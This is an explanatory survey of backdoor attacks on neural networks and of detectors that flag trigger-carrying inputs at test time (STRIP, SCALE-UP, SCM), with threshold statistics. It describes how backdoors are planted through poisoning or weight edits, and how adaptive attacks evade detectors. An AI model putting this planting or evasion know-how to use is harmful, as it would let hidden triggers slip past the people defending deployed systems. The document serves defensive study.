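# Detecting inputs that carry a backdoor trigger at test time

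## Backdoor triggers and the inputs that carry them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but it produces an output the attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a rare word in a sentence or a slight warping of a photograph. A network with a backdoor is called a trojaned or backdoored model. An input that carries the trigger is called a stamped input (papers also use triggered, poisoned or trojaned), and an input without it is called a clean input.

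Input-level detection is one defence that leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate detector to check each incoming input for a trigger. If the detector flags an input, the system can discard the model's answer. How well this can work depends on how attackers build backdoors and what forms a trigger can take.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each input is a 28 × 28 grid of grey values and the ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. Researchers also often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB, a collection of images of 43 kinds of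 traffic sign. A classifier's predictions depend on its weights, often millions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the predictions on labelled examples move closer to the right labels. Afterwards the user measures accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the problem its usual form. In its scenario, a user outsources training to a company and accepts the resulting model if its validation accuracy is high enough. An attacker inside that company would ideally use two networks, one that does the intended task and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. But the user has already fixed the architecture, so the attacker has to build the trigger detector into the weights of a single ordinary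 network. Training on poisoned data does this with little effort.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a small example of a backdoor in *STRIP*, the paper that introduced their detector. They put a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 600 MNIST training digits, changed all 600 labels to 7 and trained a network on these together with clean digits. The trojaned model labelled 98.86% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for an untampered model. It labelled 99.86% of test digits with the square in the corner as 7, whatever digit they showed. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of stamped inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

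Training produces this behaviour because the relabelled digits have little in common except the square, and associating the square with the label 7 lowers the training error without disturbing anything else. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found direct signs of such a shortcut in traffic-sign models. They poisoned the training set with 200 stamped images, all from one class, and the resulting model still classified more than half of the stamped images from all classes as the target class. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, the model assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target. The trigger leads the model to the target label largely independently of the rest of the picture, and several families of detectors depend on that.

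Measuring accuracy on a validation set does not reveal the backdoor because the set contains only clean images. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored digit classifiers, one for every ordered pair of different digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The classifiers' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. Even when a backdoor reduces accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 models of Gao and colleagues, which lost about one point, the user has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with. A test set would reveal the backdoor only if it contained the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

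A backdoor attack can work with very few poisoned training examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added 115 images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 80%, without knowing the model or seeing the rest of the data. Attackers with more access have more options, and *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by whether the attacker controls only the training data, the training process as well, or the model itself.

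An attacker who controls training can influence how closely an input must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) used a slight warping of the image as the trigger. They noticed that ordinary poisoning taught the network to respond to pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy to find. They made the network learn the exact warp by adding a "noise mode" to training. About 10% of the images received the secret warp and the target label, while another 20% received a randomly altered warp and kept their correct label.

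An attacker who can change a finished model's weights can install a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited weights directly and kept the attack success rate above 96% across four datasets and four architectures. The attack in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) replaces a narrow strip of a working network, often one channel wide, with a small network trained to activate only when the trigger appears. Attackers can also change weights while they are stored in a computer's memory. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), earlier work had shown that flipping a single bit can install a backdoor in some models. Searching the training data cannot detect these attacks because they do not alter it.

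### The attacks that recur in tests

Papers test detectors against roughly the same attacks, and the names of these attacks have become shorthand for types of trigger.

BadNets puts a patch, such as a small white square, in the same spot on every image that carries the trigger. In an outdoor trial by Gu and colleagues, the model labeled a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

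Blend, an attack by Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second picture over the whole image. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as overlays. If *x* is the clean image and *k* is the overlay, the stamped image is α*k* + (1 − α)*x*. A small α makes the overlay hard for a person to notice.

Both of these triggers are input-agnostic, meaning that one fixed pattern works on almost any image. WaNet instead shifts an image's existing pixels along one smooth, fixed warping field, without adding a pattern. In a test, human inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with at most 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger. The field stays the same, but the pixel changes it causes differ from image to image, which is presumably why Hou and colleagues list WaNet as a sample-specific attack.

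In ISSBA, no two images carry the same trigger, which meets the strict definition of "sample-specific" that *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) set out. An encoder network hides a short string in each image as invisible noise that depends on the image. The attacker only needs to poison the training data.

TaCT, from Tang and colleagues, uses a source-specific trigger, which works only on images from classes the attacker picked. Besides the poisoned images, the attacker adds "cover" images, which come from other classes and are stamped with the trigger but keep their correct labels. With 2% poisoned and 0.1% cover images in the training set, the model classified 97% of stamped images from the source class as the target class, but only 12.1% of stamped images from other classes.

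Physical triggers are objects in front of the camera. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday items on their faces or heads. With a quarter of the training set poisoned, six of the items reached a success rate of at least 98% on one common face-recognition network. The seventh, a pair of earrings, reached 69%, apparently because the edge of the face has little influence on the models' predictions.

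A camera also shifts and rescales whatever it records, which can break a digital trigger. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) moved a BadNets patch by two or three pixels, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. They then randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training. The resulting attack survived the same changes at test time and also worked on printed images photographed from different distances. Later comparisons call this version PhysicalBA. In *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the transformation itself is the trigger. For example, the backdoor may activate only on images rotated to a particular angle, with no foreign object or pattern added.

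### Where a defender can act

*TimeGuard* (2026) lists four stages at which a defender can intervene. Before training, the defender can search the data for poisoned samples and remove them. During training, the defender can limit the influence of suspicious samples so that the backdoor never forms. After training, the defender can inspect the model or repair it, for example by training it further on clean data. Finally, the defender can check each input as it arrives. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes the detector used at this stage as typically sitting between the user and the model.

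The choice depends largely on who the defender is. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger has missed the first two opportunities. It may still be able to examine the weights, but Hou and colleagues point out that most defences before the input stage involve training or fine-tuning a model, and many users of third-party models lack the computing power for that. This argument favours their own detector, but the difference in computing power they describe does matter for a small organisation.

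Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor, usually once, before anyone relies on the model. Input-level detection checks each input for a trigger but leaves the backdoor in place. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction and compares an input-level detector to a firewall that blocks malicious samples and helps trace their source.

### What the defender has and lacks

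The input-level defender has a model that they cannot change or lack the resources to change. With black-box access, the defender sees only the model's outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the predicted label. Customers who send images to somebody else's server normally have this kind of access. With white-box access, the defender also sees the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Guo and colleagues designed their method for black-box access that returns only labels, while the method of Hou and colleagues needs white-box access.

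Most methods also assume a clean reference set, a small collection of inputs that the defender trusts to be free of triggers. Gao and colleagues assume that the user has held back some validation images. Guo and colleagues offer two versions of their method, one that uses no clean images and one that uses a few from each class.

The defender lacks three more important things: knowledge of the trigger, which may have any shape, size or position; the training data; and even a single stamped example. An attacker who delivers a trojaned model has no reason to include data or examples that would reveal the backdoor. The builder of a spam filter can learn from thousands of spam messages, but a backdoor detector in this setting has to work out what is abnormal using only clean inputs and some assumption about how a trojaned model behaves when the trigger is present.

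Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the training set and the model and can choose any trigger. Tang and colleagues consider an attacker who may also know which defence is in use and try to evade it. Such an adaptive attacker can look for the assumption behind a detector and build a backdoor that violates it. TaCT does this to detectors that rely on a trigger working on every image.

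### How tests measure detection

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of stamped inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. *DetectViT* (2026) uses both terms this way. If a detector flags 940 of 1,000 stamped images and 30 of 1,000 clean ones, its TPR is 94% and its FPR is 3%. The miss rate, which is the share of stamped images that the detector fails to flag, is 6%. Gao and colleagues use terms from access control instead. They call the FPR the false rejection rate and the miss rate the false acceptance rate, so a good detector has low values on both.

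Both rates change with the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, papers report the AUROC (some write AUC), the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn stamped input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly drawn clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0; Guo and colleagues treat anything below 0.55 as a failure. A value well under 0.5 means the detector tends to score stamped inputs as less suspicious than clean ones.

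A trigger may not work on every stamped input. Gao and colleagues tested a source-specific trigger and found that stamped images of ships and trucks, which lay outside the source classes, went to the target class only 19.7% and 12.4% of the time. They argued that such images can be accepted as clean, and they measured their detector only on stamped images from the source classes. Under that convention, letting a harmless stamped ship through is not an error, but under the plain definition of the TPR it is a miss.

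## Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Input-level detectors measure different things, but they all follow the same three steps. The detector first transforms the input *x* into something easier to judge, *T*(*x*), such as the model's predicted label, its predictions on several altered copies of the input, or the activations in one of its layers. A scoring function *s* then turns *T*(*x*) into one number, the suspicion score. Finally, the detector flags the input if the score reaches a threshold τ.

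The detector in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) assumes that a model needs only a few pixels to classify a stamped image. It looks for the pixels that the prediction depends on, and the score is the size of that set. A low score is suspicious, so the threshold lies a chosen number of standard deviations below the average score for clean images.

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) formulates this common structure as a statistical hypothesis test. This formulation shows which of a detector's two error rates a defender can guarantee in advance.

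### Testing whether an input is clean

A hypothesis test rejects a default assumption, the null hypothesis, when the observation would be very unusual if that assumption were true. Xian and colleagues' null hypothesis is that *T*(*x*) comes from the distribution that clean inputs produce. The alternative is only that it does not. They could not use "the input carries a trigger" as the alternative because the defender does not know how stamped inputs are distributed.

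A defender with a clean reference set can bound the false positive rate (FPR), because it depends only on clean inputs. The true positive rate (TPR) depends on the attacker's choices, and Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove anything about it without assumptions about the attack. Any useful detector lets some range of scores pass, and the formulation allows a trigger whose stamped inputs all score within that range. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses a similar formulation to analyze when detection is possible.

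A defender who has some poisoned examples can make "poisoned" the null hypothesis, so that the threshold limits how often poisoned inputs pass as clean. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for collections of image–text pairs. It first picks out pairs that are very probably poisoned, then uses them as the reference set. At test time, the defender usually has no such examples.

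Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that an input is unusual. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *IDEA* with GUI agents, models that operate a phone or computer from screenshots. Their detector first measures how far the agent's internal state lies from its normal range, which clears about 95% of clean steps. A closer check of the other 5% wrongly flagged about one in seven, so all the false alarms came from unusual but harmless screens.

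### Choosing the threshold

Gao and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the clean scores. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), which introduced the TeCo detector, tries three options: a threshold estimated from a few clean images, one fixed value for all attacks, and a value such as 1 chosen without any data.

A percentile threshold sets the FPR only approximately. If 5% of the reference inputs exceed the threshold, it may still flag more or less than 5% of clean inputs, because the reference set is a random sample and another sample would have given another threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that the measured error was at most 5%. The true error was below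 5% in only about half of them.

Xian and colleagues correct for this with a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that ranks a new observation among past ones and needs no model of how the data are distributed. The defender chooses a maximum FPR, α, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. With *n* clean reference inputs, the threshold is the score below which this share of the reference scores falls:

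1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

The square root is a safety margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below a value is within this margin of the true share, for all values at once. If the threshold's percentile is raised by this margin, the true FPR is at most α with the same probability. This holds for any scoring function, even a poor one, provided that the scores are continuous and that the reference inputs and future clean inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

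With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 reference inputs, the default number used by Xian and colleagues, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043. For a maximum FPR of 10%, the threshold is therefore the 94.3rd percentile. For a maximum of 1%, it would be the 103.3rd percentile, which does not exist. The guarantee covers only values of α above about 4.3%, and guaranteeing an FPR of 1% requires about 18,400 clean inputs. For smaller values of α than the reference set supports, the method uses the highest reference score as the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies.

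Most of this reference-set requirement comes from the inequality rather than the problem itself. Tong and colleagues calculate the exact probability that a threshold at a given rank among the clean scores lets the error exceed α. If the threshold is the highest of *n* scores, that probability is (1 − α)^*n*, so keeping it at or below δ requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) reference inputs. The table compares the two requirements for δ = 0.05.

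| Guaranteed maximum FPR | Clean inputs needed, Xian and colleagues | Clean inputs needed, Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 740 | 59 |
| 1% | about 18,400 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 1.8 million | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 184 million | 29,956 |

By the exact calculation, a threshold at the highest of 1,000 clean scores keeps the FPR below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so this fallback is much safer than the theorem suggests. By the same calculation, a defender who can accept an FPR of 1% can lower the threshold to the fifth-highest score, which catches at least as many stamped inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the looser inequality does so badly here because it adds the same margin at every level, and that margin is much larger than the small error rates that matter in detecting outliers.

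Many later detectors use a simpler conformal threshold with a weaker guarantee. With a reference set of 1,000 clean scores and a target of 1%, the detector flags an input if at most nine of those scores are as high as the input's own. The FPR is then at most 1% on average over all possible reference sets, but a defender has only one. Bates and colleagues show that the FPR for a particular reference set follows a Beta distribution, and they warn that with a 1% target the FPR can exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 clean inputs. By their formula, this happens to about one defender in thirty. When Kou and colleagues divided their clean data in 20 different ways, the average FPR was 0.6% to 0.8%, below the 1% target, but the worst division gave 2.3%. That figure is rough because it is based on seven false alarms among 298 steps.

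A very small set of clean examples leaves little choice of threshold. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets its threshold with 20 to 100 clean examples and reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. It found that detection stayed high with a few dozen examples. With 20, the threshold has to be the highest clean score to keep the average FPR under 5%, which gives an average of 1/21, or 4.8%. High confidence that the FPR is under 5% requires at least 59 examples.

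Scores with only a few possible values cause a different problem. If the target FPR is 1% but more than 1% of clean inputs share the highest possible score, a threshold that flags that score exceeds the target, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Kou and colleagues adapted SCALE-UP, a detector by Guo and colleagues, to GUI agents and calibrated it for a 1% FPR. The adapted detector never raised an alarm, because its scores tied at the threshold.

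All these guarantees assume that clean traffic resembles the reference set. *RPP* (2026), which uses a conformal threshold to find poisoned samples, lists this among its requirements. If a traffic-sign model's reference images all date from summer, the guarantees do not limit how many snowy signs a detector flags in January. Collecting a new reference set from recent traffic helps only if that traffic is free of triggers. With 1,000 reference inputs and a 1% false-alarm target, ten inputs that carry the trigger and have very high scores are enough to raise the threshold to their own level.

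### From the best possible score to a practical one

The threshold controls false alarms, but how many stamped inputs the detector catches also depends on the score. The best score gives the highest TPR that the limit on the FPR allows. If the defender knew the distributions of both clean and stamped inputs, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give this score as the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the input is among stamped inputs divided by how probable it is among clean ones.

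Xian and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which the defender can calculate this ratio. They assumed that clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The model is a linear classifier that assigns an input *x* to the target class if θ·*x* > 0, where θ is its list of weights. The trigger adds a fixed vector γ of known length *c* to every input.

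The attacker wants as many stamped inputs as possible to cross the classifier's boundary. For a given θ, the attack success rate is highest when γ points in the same direction as θ, so the trigger must be γ* = *c*θ/‖θ‖. A defender who can read the weights can therefore calculate the trigger and, with it, the distribution of stamped inputs. The best score for an input *z* is then

exp( *z*ᵀΣ⁻¹*z* − (*z* − γ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − γ*) )

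The first term in the exponent is the input's squared distance from the centre of the clean inputs, and the second is its squared distance from the centre of the stamped ones. Both are Mahalanobis distances, which give more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs vary little.

Real networks are not linear, and their weights do not reveal the trigger so easily. The practical score of Xian and colleagues therefore keeps only the distance from the clean centre. It also replaces the raw input with φ(*z*), the activations in a layer near the end of the network. The authors call it the shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis score, or SCM:

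*s*(*z*) = (φ(*z*) − μ)ᵀ *M*⁻¹ (φ(*z*) − μ), with *M* = (1 − β)*S* + β(tr(*S*)/*d*)*I*

Here μ is the average activation vector of the reference set, *S* is its covariance matrix, *d* is the number of activations, tr(*S*)/*d* is their average variance and *I* is the identity matrix. β, between 0 and 1, controls how far *M* moves from *S* towards a matrix that treats all directions alike.

This "shrinkage" is necessary because the score divides by the variance in each direction, and a small sample gives poor estimates of the smallest variances. The layer used in one of their networks, a VGG19, has 4,096 activations. A thousand reference images cannot vary in that many independent directions, so some estimated variances are exactly zero and the matrix *S* has no inverse.

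The threshold has a similar problem, because clean inputs used to estimate μ and *S* get lower scores than new clean inputs, and a threshold based on them would be too low. Kou and colleagues had fewer inputs for the estimate than the model had activations, and all of these inputs received exactly the same score. They set the threshold with separate clean data. To choose β, Xian and colleagues split their reference set in two and looked for a value at which a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the two parts. This gave β = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

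Subtracting the two distances in the original formula cancels the squared terms in *z*, so the best score measures only how far the input has moved in a direction fixed by the trigger. SCM measures distance in every direction, which makes it a general test for unusual activations. The proof that the likelihood ratio is optimal does not extend to SCM, so its use has to be justified by experiments. The assumption of a normal distribution is also doubtful. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) found it untenable for more advanced attacks, such as those whose trigger changes with the input.

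### How the practical score performed

Xian and colleagues tested SCM against ten image attacks, using a ResNet-18 network and 1,000 clean reference images. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Blended | faint overlay | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| TrojanNN | patch computed from the model's own neurons | 0.99 | 0.99 |
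| SIG | faint stripes; poisoned training images keep their correct labels | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | pattern generated for each image | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| SSBA (the same as ISSBA) | invisible noise that differs for each image | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TaCT | source-specific patch | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Blend | overlay designed to leave few traces in the activations | 0.96 | 0.99 |
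| Adaptive Patch | patches designed to leave few traces in the activations | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The results on CIFAR-10 are strong throughout, but on GTSRB, SCM struggles with TaCT and SIG. One likely reason is that it uses a single centre for all 43 kinds of traffic sign. If a trigger makes the activations look like those of an ordinary member of the target class, nothing about them is unusual. SIG may also be harder to detect because only around 80% of its stamped images fooled the model, and a detector has less to find in the others. The paper is inconsistent about the two adaptive attacks on GTSRB, but the curves in its appendix suggest that Adaptive Blend was harder to detect.

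The choice of β matters for the difficult cases, although the authors describe it as unimportant. On GTSRB, raising β from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67 for TaCT and from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG. A defender cannot test which value works better, because that would require images stamped with the trigger. Detection was also somewhat harder when less of the training data was poisoned. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.94 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.88 with 0.3%.

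Xian and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade detectors of this kind. LIRA and their own "M-attack" add a penalty during training that pulls the activations of stamped images towards those of clean ones, and M-attack measures the gap with the Mahalanobis distance itself. SCM's AUROC on GTSRB fell to 0.86 and 0.82. It still did better than the two other detectors, but an attacker who puts more effort into the penalty might lower its AUROC further.

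A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many triggered inputs at the thresholds people would use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. Kou and colleagues tested 14 detectors on five backdoors, setting each detector to a target FPR of 1%. One of the backdoors makes the agent click on a small icon wherever it appears on the screen. On this backdoor, a plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.989 but caught only 53% of the steps where the icon appeared, and only 28% at a target FPR of 0.5%. Their own detector had almost the same AUROC, 0.991, but caught 96% at the 1% target.

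### Why most alarms are false

Even an FPR of 1% can be too high. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which carry a trigger, and its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 95 of the 100 requests that carry a trigger and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are real.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of requests that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

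π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the FPR than on the TPR. Raising the TPR in the example to 100% would add five true alarms. Lowering the FPR to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms would be real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million events a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

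Intrusion attempts happen regularly enough for a site to estimate their number, but the owner of a backdoor decides when to use it and may do so only once. The defender therefore does not know π, the fraction of inputs that carry the trigger. For most models π is probably zero, in which case every alarm is false.

### What to do with a flagged input

An operator can refuse to answer a flagged request. This stops the attack at once, but in the example it also turns away 9,999 legitimate users. The same people may be refused repeatedly, since false alarms tend to come from unusual inputs. Refusal makes most sense where a wrong answer is dangerous and getting no answer is only a nuisance, as with a face-recognition lock that can ask for a password instead.

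A person can review flagged inputs when there are few of them. Reviewing the 10,094 alarms at one minute each would take 168 hours. The reviewer only has to check whether the model's answer is right, not find the trigger, which may be invisible. A stop sign that the model labels as a speed limit is a problem whatever the cause. Kou and colleagues use human review for their GUI agents. Their detector finishes before the agent acts, and the operator receives the proposed action and the part of the screen that seems to have caused it. They advise against asking the agent to try again, because a trojaned model could repeat the attack.

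The simplest option is to answer the request and log the alarm. Logging does not prevent the first attack, but it can reveal patterns, such as one account that causes many alarms. An analyst who works through a log in batches can also control the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, which is more useful than controlling the FPR. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, remains valid with conformal scores, on average over reference sets. The procedure needs a lot of clean data when triggers are rare. To pick out 100 inputs from a million and expect at most ten of them to be false alarms, the analyst needs about 100,000 clean reference inputs, because each flagged input must look more suspicious than every input in the reference set.

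## Detectors that alter the input and watch the prediction

The label a model gives a stamped input depends almost entirely on the trigger. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can still test for this by disturbing the input, running the model again and checking whether the label changes. With enough disturbance, the model stops labelling a clean photograph of a dog as a dog, but a stamped photograph should keep the attacker's label as long as the trigger survives.

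Three well-known detectors watch how the prediction responds to different alterations of the input. STRIP (2019) blends the input with other images, SCALE-UP (2023) brightens it, and TeCo (2023) corrupts it with noise, blur and similar effects. Newer detectors outperform all three, but researchers still use them as baselines. Most of their failures come from triggers that stop working when the input is altered.

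### Blending the input with other images

STRIP draws *N* images at random from the clean reference set and blends each with the input by taking a weighted sum of the two images' pixels. The model then classifies all the blended copies. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. The model's predictions varied widely when they blended the clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. After they added the trigger square to the 8 and repeated the blending, the model predicted 7, the attacker's target, every time.

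The suspicion score is the average Shannon entropy of the predictions. If *y*ₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for blended copy *n*, the score is

*H*(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same share, which for ten classes gives 3.32 bits. Suppose the model gives a blended copy the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes and zero for the rest. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, the entropy is 0.09 bits. For one of the triggers on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues flagged inputs whose copies had an average entropy of 0.28 bits or less. That threshold would flag an input whose copies all resembled the second example, but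 not one whose copies all resembled the first.

The boundary of 0.28 comes from clean images alone. Gao and colleagues assumed that clean entropies follow a normal distribution, estimated its mean and standard deviation, and put the boundary at the percentile that matches the FPR they wanted. The mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30. The first percentile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 0.27, the reported boundary up to rounding. The method fails for very low FPRs because a normal distribution extends below zero, while entropy cannot be negative. For the square on MNIST, an FPR of 0.05% would require a boundary below zero, so the detector would never raise an alarm. Using a percentile of the measured clean entropies avoids this problem.

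The first tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 stamped images for each trigger, with *N* = 100. The table gives the results at an FPR of 1%.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean entropy of clean images (bits) | Boundary (bits) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart shape over the whole image | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
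| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues reported a miss rate of 1.85% for the square on MNIST at an FPR of 1%, and bringing it below 1% required an FPR of 3%. They wrote that an FPR of 1% always kept the miss rate below 1% in these tests, which is true of the average (0.46%) but not of the square. On the colour images, entropy completely separated clean inputs from stamped ones. With the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 bits, and the highest of any stamped image was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit.

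The weaker result on MNIST probably has to do with the formula. Gao and colleagues explain STRIP by labels that change from one blend to the next, but the formula measures only how uncertain the model is about each blend, not whether the labels differ between blends. If a model assigned ten different labels across 100 blends of a clean 8, with complete confidence each time, the score would be zero and STRIP would flag the image. Blending two photographs usually leaves a model uncertain, so in practice changing labels and high entropy tend to occur together. A digit classifier is more often confident about a blend, which would explain why clean digits averaged only about 0.2 bits, close to the entropy of the stamped ones.

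STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image and is strong enough to survive blending. A source-specific trigger breaks the first assumption because it works only on images from certain classes, and each blend adds content from other classes. In a test with seven source classes, Gao and colleagues found that stamped and clean images still had different entropy distributions. However, they concluded that a defender without stamped examples could not use the difference, and they left such triggers to future work. Blending also interferes with triggers that depend on the whole image. If a photograph warped by WaNet is blended with an ordinary one, half of the blend is not warped, and the noise that ISSBA hides in a photograph fits only that photograph. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC for STRIP of 0.475 against WaNet and 0.498 against ISSBA, no better than guessing.

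This weakness also depends on the network. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* includes a test of STRIP on an attack that generates a new pattern for each image. On the same 200-class set of photographs, the AUROC was 0.42 for a convolutional network and 0.94 for a transformer. Repeated runs gave nearly the same numbers, so a poor result on one architecture does not show that STRIP will fail on another. The authors attributed the difference to the choice of network but could not explain it further.

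Results conflict on how well STRIP detects faint triggers. When Gao and colleagues made a trigger 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.1% of the images carrying it, at an FPR of 0.5%. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained much worse results with their own version of STRIP. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it caught 63% of images with a faint trigger and wrongly flagged 33% of clean ones. On GTSRB, it caught 74% and wrongly flagged 11%. They argue that blending weakens an already faint trigger until the model no longer responds to it. They were promoting a rival detector, but their explanation is plausible, and later work in another setting found the same effect.

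STRIP takes less computation than retraining a model, but it more than doubles the computation needed to answer a request. On a traffic-sign model with *N* = 10, the ordinary prediction took 4.6 milliseconds, and STRIP added 0.1 for blending and 6.0 for the ten extra predictions. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the computation. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing *N* until the spread of the clean entropies settles. Ten copies were enough on GTSRB, where every stamped image had lower entropy than every clean one.

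Xue and colleagues replaced the blending with a single faint pattern, known as a universal adversarial perturbation. An optimization procedure computes the pattern from the model and 300 clean images, so that adding it to almost any clean image changes the predicted label. The detector adds the pattern to each input and flags the input if the label stays the same, which takes two predictions instead of dozens. A perturbation computed separately for each input works less well, because the most effective way to move a stamped image's prediction away from the attacker's label is to disrupt the trigger. The universal pattern comes from clean images and mostly leaves the trigger intact.

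The method caught at least 99.6% of images stamped with the trigger on three datasets, but it also flagged 9.3% of clean images on Fashion-MNIST, 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on GTSRB. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes of equal size, so a false positive rate near 10% would fit a pattern that pushes nearly every image into one class. Clean images already in that class would keep their label and be flagged. The detector outputs only yes or no, so a defender cannot lower the false positive rate by moving a threshold.

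### Brightening every pixel

STRIP needs the model's probabilities, which many online services do not return, while SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues, needs only labels. SCALE-UP builds on an earlier finding that raising a trigger's pixel values does not weaken the attack and can strengthen it. A defender does not know which pixels belong to the trigger, so SCALE-UP multiplies the values of all pixels.

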